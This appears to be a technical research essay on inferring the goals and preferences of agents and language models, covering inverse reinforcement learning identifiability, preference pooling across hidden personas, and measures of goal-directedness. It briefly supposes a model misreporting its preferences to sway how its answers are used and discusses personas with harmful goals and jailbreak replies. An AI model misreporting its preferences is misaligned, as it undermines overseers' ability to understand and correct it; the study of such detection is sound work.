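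$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - v(s)]\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

If we take logarithms and rearrange, we get the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

An observer who watches for long enough learns the policy $\pi$, but $\pi$ does not constrain the value function $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any $v$, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the rewards.

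Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a workshop. It has a "hall" button and a "workshop" button, and pressing one takes the robot to that room or keeps it there. In both rooms it presses "workshop" 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, both of these reward functions produce that behaviour exactly:

| Room and button | Reward for pressing "workshop" | Reward for being in the workshop |
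|---|---|---|
| Hall, "workshop" | 1.39 | 0 |
| Hall, "hall" | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop, "workshop" | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| Workshop, "hall" | 0 | 1.54 |

A reward of 1.54 that arrives one step later is worth $0.9 \times 1.54 = 1.39$ now, so the robot has the same reason to press the button whether it gets 1.39 now or 1.54 a step later. If being in the workshop gives a reward of 10, the robot will still press "workshop" 80% of the time even if pressing it gives 7.61 less reward than pressing "hall".

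Fitted utilities for one-off choices avoid most of this ambiguity. If nothing follows from the choice, we can set $\gamma = 0$, and the formula leaves only one unknown constant for each menu of options. But this depends heavily on the assumption that nothing follows. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted, and such a method could give wrong results for a model that chose its answers for their later effects.

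### Changing the setting to learn more

We can separate the robot's two reward functions by changing what its buttons do. Suppose someone locks the workshop from the outside. A robot in the hall now stays there whichever button it presses, and a robot in the workshop can leave but can't come back. If the robot knows this, the two reward functions predict different behaviour:

| | Reward for pressing "workshop" | Reward for being in the workshop |
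|---|---|---|
| Presses "workshop" in the hall | 80% | 50% |
| Presses "workshop" in the workshop | 80% | 99.95% |

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent has the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, its two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. A difference in how much the agent discounts later rewards can also be enough. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the robot would still press "workshop" 80% of the time if it were rewarded for pressing, but only 68% of the time if it were rewarded for being in the workshop.

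Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments differ enough for an agent's behaviour in them to reveal its reward. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but both must give the same reward for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. We can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when $2n - 1$ of those equations are independent. In a grid with 100 squares, two environments were enough when the agent's moves went astray 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

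*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose the environments. If any environment is possible, a small number of well-chosen experiments can determine the rewards except for their scale and starting point, which no experiment can reveal. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are therefore indistinguishable from (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The scale stays unknown because the agents never make mistakes. Cao and colleagues can recover it because their agents are noisy and they assume that the observer knows how noisy. Given that noise level, an agent that often passes up the better of two options must see little difference between them.

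An agent that is indifferent to everything is a special problem for Amin and Singh, because it may do anything. It could happen to act like an agent with definite goals in every experiment, so no procedure is guaranteed to identify both kinds of agent correctly.

### The reward has to stay the same

All three results require the reward to stay fixed while the environment changes. This is often a reasonable assumption for a maze agent, since we can move a wall without changing what attracts the agent. It is much less safe for a chat model, because we usually change the model's environment by describing it differently, and that description is part of the context that may change what the model pursues. If we tell the model that its choice will affect a hospital instead of a game, we change the consequences of its actions, but we may also change which persona it enacts.

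With three or more actions, we can check whether the two policies share a reward function. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so the equations outnumber the unknowns, and almost certainly no single reward function fits two arbitrarily chosen policies. Cao and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, which says that the shared reward function either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, with 18 states and five actions, only 35 of the 90 equations were independent, so the two policies had to satisfy 55 further conditions to be consistent with one reward function.

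Even the robot's two buttons allow a test, because one of its four equations is redundant. Suppose that after someone locks the workshop, the robot presses the buttons at random in the hall but still presses "hall" 20% of the time in the workshop. Its behaviour in the hall implies that it gets its reward for being in the workshop. But then it should almost never leave the workshop, so no single reward function fits both buildings.

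A failed test shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption of a shared reward. The robot may not have noticed the lock, its choices may be noisier in the second building, or it may plan only one step ahead. Real data also has sampling error, which can be large if the two environments are nearly alike. A failed test is good evidence of a context-dependent goal only if we have separate reasons to think the agent understood both settings and was about equally careful in each.

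### When each context has its own reward

If the test fails because the goal changed, we have to infer the goal separately in each context. Behaviour under the Damien Kross prompt no longer helps us infer the goal under the Assistant's prompt, or vice versa. Each persona has its own unknown value function and needs at least two environments of its own, so seven personas need at least 14 experiments, whereas a shared reward would have needed two.

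Even if we put the persona into the state, so that one reward function covers everything, the theorems don't let us identify the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable that the agent can't influence and that changes, if at all, only according to its own previous value. A courier's label is such a variable, and so is a persona prompt that someone else has written.

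Any reward function that fits an agent's behaviour still fits after adding a bonus that depends only on the persona, say 100 points per step for being Kross. The agent collects the bonus whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't change its behaviour in any environment. Multiplying all of Kross's rewards by a hundred doesn't change its behaviour either.

Even with the bonus missing, we can predict behaviour within each persona. Rolland and colleagues show this with a grid where wind pushes the agent. They could not recover the reward because the agent cannot control the wind. But after they watched experts under four wind patterns, any reward that fitted the experts' behaviour also predicted the best behaviour under new patterns. The bonus starts to matter if the agent can partly control its context, like the agent that could edit the command on its screen.

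How often a model chooses one task over another under each persona isn't enough to compare the strength of the personas' preferences. Suppose a model picks its favourite of two tasks 75% of the time as the Assistant and 99% of the time as Kross. If $\beta$ is the same for both, the gap in utility, in units of $1/\beta$, is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ for the Assistant and $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ for Kross, so Kross's preference is about four times as strong. But the model would make the same choices if the two preferences were equally strong and $\beta$ were about four times as high for Kross. To compare strengths, we need a further assumption, such as that the noise is equal under every persona or that both personas value some reference outcome equally.

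### Pooling choices when the context is hidden

So far the observer has known which context produced each choice. But in a large log of conversations, nobody may have recorded which persona was active, and a model can also slip into a persona that no prompt asked for. Fitting one set of utilities to all the choices will still produce a result, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what that result means in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

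They had human raters in mind. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores a chat model's replies, on many people's choices between pairs of replies. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, under which

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity, their mood, or the standard they were applying. They prove that the fitted utilities rank options by Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, an option's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen over another option, across all the contexts in the data.

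The proof is short. Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of all comparisons between $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each utility is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The right side is proportional to the Borda count. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the term for $c = a$, to both sides makes the left side the sum of $\sigma(x - \hat{u}(c))$ over all options $c$, evaluated at $x = \hat{u}(a)$. That sum is the same increasing function of $x$ for every option $a$, so an option has a higher fitted utility exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

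We can recast one of their examples in terms of personas. A model adopts one of three personas, at the frequencies in the table, and always picks the task that its current persona values more.

| Task | Persona 1 (60%) | Persona 2 (30%) | Persona 3 (10%) | Average utility | Average chance of winning | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Fix a bug | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
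| Sort a list | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

The poem has more than twice the average utility of the bug fix, and it beats both other tasks 60% of the time. The fit still ranks the bug fix first, because the bug fix beats sorting a list 90% of the time. Comparisons record only which task won, so the first persona's strong preference for poems (10 against 3) counts no more than its slight preference for fixing a bug over sorting a list.

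A careful analyst could notice a problem here, because the fitted utilities predict that the poem beats the bug fix 46% of the time, when it actually does so 60% of the time. In other cases, the comparisons don't reveal the problem. Suppose two personas are equally common and both give task $a$ a utility of 0. If one gives task $b$ a utility of 3 and the other gives it −1, the average for $b$ is 1. If they instead give it 1 and −3, the average is −1. Each task wins half the time in both cases, so the two cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons. The fit does get the order right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but a persona that reverses some preferences and leaves others alone doesn't do this.

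### From human raters to personas

The proof is about how we fit the utilities and doesn't depend on who made the choices, so it also applies to a model's choices pooled across personas, as long as each persona is equally likely to face every pair. If the prompts that bring out the Kross persona also tend to offer harmful tasks, the theorem no longer applies as it stands.

The result should be interpreted differently for personas than for human raters. The average over a pool of raters at least describes the people in that pool, whereas the proportions of personas depend on the prompts that an experimenter or a company's users happened to write. If there were more conversations with the second persona and fewer with the first, the poem would do worse, even though no persona's preferences had changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters may misreport their preferences to influence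 the outcome. A model could do the same only if it had information about how someone would use its answers and a goal that the outcome affected.

Their experiment with reward models shows what fitting one model to pooled data can hide. They used a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When they first trained on all of it, the reward model could infer from the user's message which standard applied. To hide that context, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

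To detect hidden context, one study fitted each option's utility with a mean and a spread instead of a single number. The means accounted for 89% of the variation in utility under one standard, 77% under another, and 53% when the data combined both. Mazeika and colleagues used the same formula to fit utilities to language models, so a wide spread for an outcome in their work might mean that the model valued it differently in different contexts. Ordinary noise widens the spread in the same way, so it might also be the cause.

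### Separating the personas again

If we know that a pool contains several sets of preferences, we might try to recover each of them. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models has $k$ sets of utilities and a frequency for each. With $m$ options, it has $km - 1$ unknowns, because only relative utilities matter and the frequencies add up to 1. Pairwise choices give one probability per pair, or $m(m-1)/2$ in total, so two personas need at least five options and seven need at least 15. With fewer options, many different mixtures will fit the probabilities perfectly.

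Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with enough options, pairwise probabilities determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models except in a vanishingly small share of cases. In one of these exceptions, half the choices come from a persona with utilities $u$ and half from its exact opposite, with utilities $-u$. Since $\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d) = 1$, every option beats every other exactly 50% of the time. The data would look the same for any $u$, and for a model with no preferences, however many options there were. The closer two personas are to being opposite and equally common, the more data it takes to identify them. Kross's utilities are far from the exact opposite of the Assistant's, which should make the two easier to separate.

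Complete rankings carry more information. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by choosing the first option with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, and each later one the same way from those left. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), Zhao, Piech and Xia proved that rankings can't always identify a mixture of $k$ such models when there are $2k-1$ options or fewer. Four options are enough to identify a mixture of two.

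We don't need complete rankings if we know which choices came from the same context. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two groups. In the first, half the members rank the options $b, a, c$ and half rank them $c, a, b$. In the second, half rank them $a, b, c$ and half rank them $c, b, a$. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so pairwise data can't distinguish them. We can tell them apart by asking each member to choose between $a$ and $b$ and between $a$ and $c$. Members who prefer $b$ to $a$ also prefer $a$ to $c$ in the first group, but prefer $c$ to $a$ in the second. With a language model, we could ask several questions in one conversation and record which answers came together. This assumes that the persona lasts through the conversation and that earlier answers don't sway later ones, which we would have to check.

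### Telling preferences from mistakes

Every method so far has assumed a particular relation between what the agent wants and what it does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask what happens when we have to infer that relation as well. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Many combinations produce the same policy. Three of them fit a courier that always obeys its label:

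- It wants to follow the label and does so competently.
- It wants to disobey the label but always chooses the worst action by its own standards.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these turns regardless of any reward.

All three accounts predict the same behaviour everywhere, so more observation can't tell us which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the degenerate accounts as too complicated either. Given a description of the policy, it takes only a few more lines to write a reward that gives +1 for following it, and one extra minus sign to describe the agent that does everything backwards. A realistic account of someone's values and biases would probably be longer, so a preference for short descriptions would tend to favour the degenerate accounts.

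The argument implies that we can always explain context-dependent behaviour by saying that the planner changes and the reward function doesn't. On this account, Gemma still has the Assistant's preferences under the Kross prompt but acts on them perversely. No test that relies on behaviour, including the robot's, could then rule out a shared reward. Most people would find this account absurd, but to reject it we need something besides the choices, such as a view about which mistakes are plausible or evidence about how the network produces its answers. The argument is therefore a strong objection to inferring goals from behaviour with no assumptions, but a weaker one to methods that state their assumptions and test what follows from them.

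### An attempt with 24 personas

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published this month, try to recover preferences and mistakes together. They gave three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 24 persona prompts. For 23 of these they had decided in advance how much the persona should care about each kind of outcome, though the prompts described those priorities in words. If $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ its partner's earnings and $E$ the effect on the environment, they model its utility, apart from a fixed scale, as

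$$U = w_1\,\big(X + \alpha\,(Y - X)\big) - w_2\,|Y - X| + w_3\,E.$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

The models played three games of up to five rounds with a partner whose strategy was given in the prompt. In the public goods game, contributing tokens costs the contributor but raises the players' total earnings. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

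To allow for mistakes, Abels and colleagues use five more numbers. The model may choose noisily among the actions it rates highly ($\beta$), discount the future, plan only one step ahead with probability $\omega$, tend to repeat its last action, or pick completely at random with probability $\epsilon$. With $N$ actions available, the chance of action $a$ is

$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{N},$$

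where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are the probabilities under full planning and one-step planning. A low contribution might mean that the model cares little about its partner or that it doesn't look far ahead, so they estimate all the numbers at once. They also start from the presumption that the model is competent and let the data argue otherwise. Since $\beta$ can't be negative, an agent that does everything backwards isn't among the possibilities, which is how they get past Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

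They fitted each model, persona and game separately, and also fitted a set of one-off choices adapted mainly from behavioural economics. The estimates broadly followed the intended weights:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool | One-off choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of estimates with intended weights | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Estimated weight on the environment when the prompt asks for nothing else | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

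Extreme personas were easy to tell apart, but intermediate ones were not. In the games, the average estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.05 for personas meant to ignore their partner's earnings and 0.93 for those meant to care only about them. For personas with intended weights on money of a third and a half, the estimates were 0.47 and 0.48.

The low figure for the common-pool game may be partly an identification problem. Taking less from the resource protects the environment, but it can also raise the player's own earnings because the two players get in each other's way less. An environmentalist and a selfish player will then often make the same choice, so we can infer little about their weights from it. The prompt may also have had less influence in that game, since we can't assume that the model adopted the weights the researchers asked for.

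When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their intended values and refitted only the mistakes, the model predicted new choices less well in all three games, which suggests that some departures from the intended weights are real. A fit from one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the intended weights. This is decent evidence that the estimates capture something stable in how each persona plays, but it doesn't show that they separate preferences from mistakes correctly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting both together doesn't guarantee a unique separation.

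The format of the question is part of the context. With no persona prompt, all three models valued their own and their partner's earnings about equally in one-off choices, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Preferences fitted to the one-off choices underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the games, even in the last round, when there was no future to plan for, so poor planning can't explain the gap. Either the models' preferences differ between the two formats, or the models make some mistake other than the five considered.

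### Looking for one reward in a tuned language model

Some researchers now apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models after post-training to find out what the training taught the models to pursue. Two recent methods, failure-aware IRL and IR3, each estimate a single reward function.

We can see what that assumes from the way many developers tune a model. They maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. If $\tau$ is the size of the penalty and the tuning works perfectly, the tuned model $\pi$ satisfies

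$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The unknown $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. Comparing the two models therefore shows which replies to the same prompt get more reward, but cannot show whether one prompt gets more reward than another. The persona paragraph is part of the prompt, so this is the same gap that hid the bonus for being Kross.

Some reward function will always fit an agent's behaviour if it may depend on the whole prompt, so assuming a single reward rules nothing out unless the researcher restricts the function. For example, the researcher might fit a small network to ordinary Assistant conversations and expect it to predict replies in other contexts. If the prompts in the data bring out several personas and the network can't tell them apart, the fitted reward will mix their preferences as the Borda theorem describes.

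Failure-aware IRL may be especially sensitive to goals that vary with context, because it concentrates on pairs of replies that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Those pairs are the most informative if the model has one underlying reward. But if the model has a different goal in some contexts, many of the pairs may come from those contexts, and giving them more weight would pull the single fitted reward towards a compromise that matches neither goal.

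## How to tell which description fits an agent

A single reward function, a goal taken as an input, a mixture and a list of heuristics can all fit the same records of behaviour, so we need some other way to choose between them. Three criteria help:

- How briefly can we state the description, compared with the behaviour it accounts for?
- Does it predict behaviour in contexts we didn't use to fit it?
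- If we change whatever the description treats as the goal, does behaviour change as predicted?

### Counting the cost of a description

We can measure both brevity and fit in bits. The total is the number of bits it takes to state the description plus the number it takes to record the behaviour with the description's help. For the courier that follows its label 90% of the time, recording each trip takes 2 bits with a single reward function that doesn't use the label, 1.68 with a mixture of two goals, and 0.94 with a description that uses the visible label. If either of the longer descriptions takes 20 extra bits to state, the mixture gives a smaller total than the single reward function after 63 trips, and the description with the label does so after 19.

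The same calculation works for personas. Suppose a model with ten personas makes a total of 10,000 choices between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 100. A common rule of thumb is that each number we fit to $n$ observations takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to encode, which is about 6.6 bits here.

| Description | Numbers to fit | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function for all personas | 99 | 658 |
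| A rule linking five persona traits to eight task features | 40 | 266 |
| A mixture of three utility functions | 299 | 1,987 |
| Separate utilities for each persona | 990 | 6,577 |
| A separate habit for each pair of tasks under each persona | 49,500 | about 329,000 |

The full list of habits is far longer than the data, since recording 10,000 choices with no description takes only 10,000 bits. Habits make a compact description only if they are broad, such as "avoid anything harmful". Separate utility functions for each persona have to save about 0.59 bits per choice to beat a single utility function, which is more than half of the 1 bit a choice takes with no description. If a rule that turns persona traits into preferences fits the data, it is the shortest description of all.

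We can't tell which description fits an agent from brevity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward for doing whatever the policy does takes only a few more lines to write than the policy itself.

### What each description predicts for the courier

The courier's ordinary trips left open what it would do with a new label, a swapped label or a blocked corridor. The four descriptions give different answers:

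| Change | Reward for each place and known label | Goal as an input | Mixture, with the switch set at the depot | Heuristics such as "left on red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is green | No prediction | One definite route, if labels follow a system | Left-left or right-right | Any combination of turns |
| Red becomes blue after the first door | Right at the second door | Right at the second door | Left at the second door | Right at the second door |
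| Someone blocks the usual corridor | Another route, if the reward is for arriving | Another route | Another route | Bumps into the obstruction |

The three rows together separate all four descriptions, though no single row does. The first two columns differ only for the green label, because a reward function that includes the label and a policy that takes the label as its goal can be the same function written in two ways. In practice, the two descriptions differ in whether we also have a rule that extends to untried labels.

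A failed prediction isn't always evidence that the agent lacks the goal. A courier that wants to reach the desk but can't plan will also bump into the obstruction, so we have to check separately that it can find its way around one. When the behaviour changes with the context, the shared-reward test with two environments can show that no single fixed reward function explains the behaviour in both, as long as the agent understands both environments.

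### What should happen when we change the goal

If one reward function governs an agent everywhere, changing the agent's internal representation of that function should affect behaviour in every context. If the agent takes its goal as an input, replacing the representation of one goal with that of another should make it pursue the new goal with its skills intact. If the agent is a mixture, with a switch that selects between sets of preferences, changing the switch should replace the whole set at once. If the agent relies on contextual heuristics, editing one should change behaviour only where its trigger is present, and we should be able to remove one without disturbing the others.

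In the steering experiment on Gemma, the Assistant's preference vector also changed other personas' choices, which fits a shared utility that takes the context as an input. The edits to the maze network worked less well far from the corner, which fits attractions that vary with the situation. Neither result is conclusive, because changing an agent's beliefs about where things are can also redirect it. A useful test therefore checks that the edit leaves the agent's beliefs and skills unchanged, and compares its effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

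### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between goals and reactions into a calculation. A device maps inputs directly to actions. An agent acts nearly optimally for some goal. They start with equal odds on the two and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is the same average over possible devices. A large set of devices spreads its probability thinly, so the calculation penalises complexity automatically.

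Two examples show why the choice of description doesn't depend on whether an agent has an internal planner. Describing a thermostat as reacting to the temperature takes about as many words as describing it as trying to keep the temperature near a target. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive when it runs without search, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

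The test of this idea used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible devices. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that may switch goals |
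|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | – |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | – |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |

The last row matters most for context-dependent goals. If we consider only agents with a constant goal, the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one. If we allow the goal to change, the odds favour an agent by about 700 trillion to one, even though the behaviour is the same.

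The switching model keeps the current goal with probability $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$. A switch at step 30 adds a penalty of about 4.8 units, as much as three and a half random moves, so the model favours agents whose goals rarely change. The model is a mixture with a hidden switch and has no input that could indicate the change, so the penalty applies even when an instruction makes the new goal obvious. To represent an agent that takes its goal as an input, we would have to let the instruction select the goal.

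### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function $U$ than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For an agent that chooses among $N$ actions at each step, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{N}\right)\right].$$

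The policy $\pi_\beta$ is a version of the Boltzmann policy, and it is the most random of all policies that do equally well on $U$. Choosing the best $\beta$ allows for agents of different competence. If we don't know the utility function, we take the highest score over a set of candidates.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, its score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

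For an agent whose goal varies, the score depends on which variables we allow the utility function to include. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of an agent that follows instructions only if we include the instruction. We can see this with a courier that always obeys its label, when red and blue are equally common:

| What the utility function may depend on | MEG |
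|---|---|
| Each turn separately, without the label | 0 |
| Whether the two turns match | 0.69 |
| The turns and the label | 1.39 |

These are the same savings of 0, 1 and 2 bits per trip that we found earlier, in different units. The label accounts for everything the courier does, but an observer who leaves it out could conclude that the courier has no goal.

The score also depends on how often each context occurs. If 90% of the labels are red, a simple preference for left scores 0.74, more than half the maximum, even though the courier turns right whenever the label is blue. Someone who tests a chat model mostly as the Assistant could similarly mistake a goal that depends on the persona for one that doesn't.

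MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend freely on the agent's own actions. Including the label brings this problem back. The courier's 1.39 is weak evidence of a goal because any fixed rule that maps labels to turns would get the same score. They suggest measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes instead, or penalising complicated utility functions. For the courier, we could use a building with several routes to each desk and test whether the desk it reaches depends on the label.

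### The objection that goals depend on the observer

In both methods, someone has to decide which goals to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this prevents the methods from being objective measures. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could divide these goals further, for example by whether the mouse would still want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow, and we can't determine the right level of detail from its path. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model we have chosen for it, rather than a property of the system alone.

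Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the agent avoids the problem. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) bases its measure on a policy's internals, but different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

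*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a good reply, which is that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of goals. We can then check how much the conclusion depends on that set. In the example of the triangle that switched balloons, someone who considered only constant goals would have called the triangle a device, but adding goals that switch improved the score by 62 units. The observer chose which goals to compare but not how they scored.

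The same reply works for the mouse, because "any cheese" and "this cheese" predict different behaviour if we swap the cheese for another piece. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, we don't need to choose between them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Their experiment on weights is a fair warning about reading goals from unrelated networks, but it is less of a problem for tests in which researchers change one network and observe its behaviour.

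I think the objection holds against any claim to have measured an agent's one true goal. But some descriptions still fail on new data, so they aren't all equally good.

### Consistent choices and several orderings

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models are a brief description of the models' preferences. They use two numbers for each of 500 outcomes to summarise preferences over 124,750 pairs. Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences and chose more decisively, including when the order of the options was reversed. The researchers take this as evidence that models develop value systems as they get larger.

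For this kind of question, the result favours a single utility function over a collection of unrelated habits. It doesn't show whether that function changes with context, because the researchers didn't vary the persona. A few broad heuristics, such as "more lives saved is better", could also produce a consistent ranking.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether one ordering is enough to predict a model's preferences, even within a fixed context. They had seven models compare every pair in four lists of 50 items. Two lists called for judgements about which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. The other two tested factual knowledge of the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

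The researchers tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Every model violated this condition more than ordinary noise around a single preference ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options constant. A mixture of several rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, also predicted held-out choices better than a single set of utilities.

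However, a model can violate the strict condition and still fit the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because they let the spread differ between options. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 10, 0.5 and 0.5. A then beats B 54% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 58% of the time, which violates the condition with just one set of averages. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, the formula still requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the lower of those two rates. A cycle among majority choices would therefore rule out the formula. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

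They also estimated how many orderings it takes to account for each model's answers. The estimate is 1 if one ordering accounts for all of them and 2 if two orderings are equally common.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |

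A single ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and list, so the evidence doesn't always favour a mixture. The fitting procedure also had problems with a few combinations, including OLMo's jokes. The orderings aren't necessarily values. Fitting OLMo's answers about city populations took nearly five orderings, even though those questions have correct answers, most likely because OLMo makes several kinds of mistake. An extra component can improve the fit without being a goal, as it could for the mice in the labyrinth.

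### Preferred outcomes and better work

A goal should affect more than answers to questions about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this in seven models with competition tasks in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The two prompts in each comparison differed only in whether the outcome came from the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking of outcomes. Three language models judged the two pieces without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

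| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs and has a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible but a large one isn't. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices in the same format with 94.4% accuracy on average, but failed to predict choices when the format changed.

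High-ranked outcomes didn't lead to better work than offering nothing, which is hard to explain if the model was trying to bring them about. The preferred and less preferred outcomes may have been too similar to affect the work differently, since three of the four sets were about saving lives and even a low-ranked outcome was a good one, but that wouldn't explain why offering a good outcome was no better than offering none.

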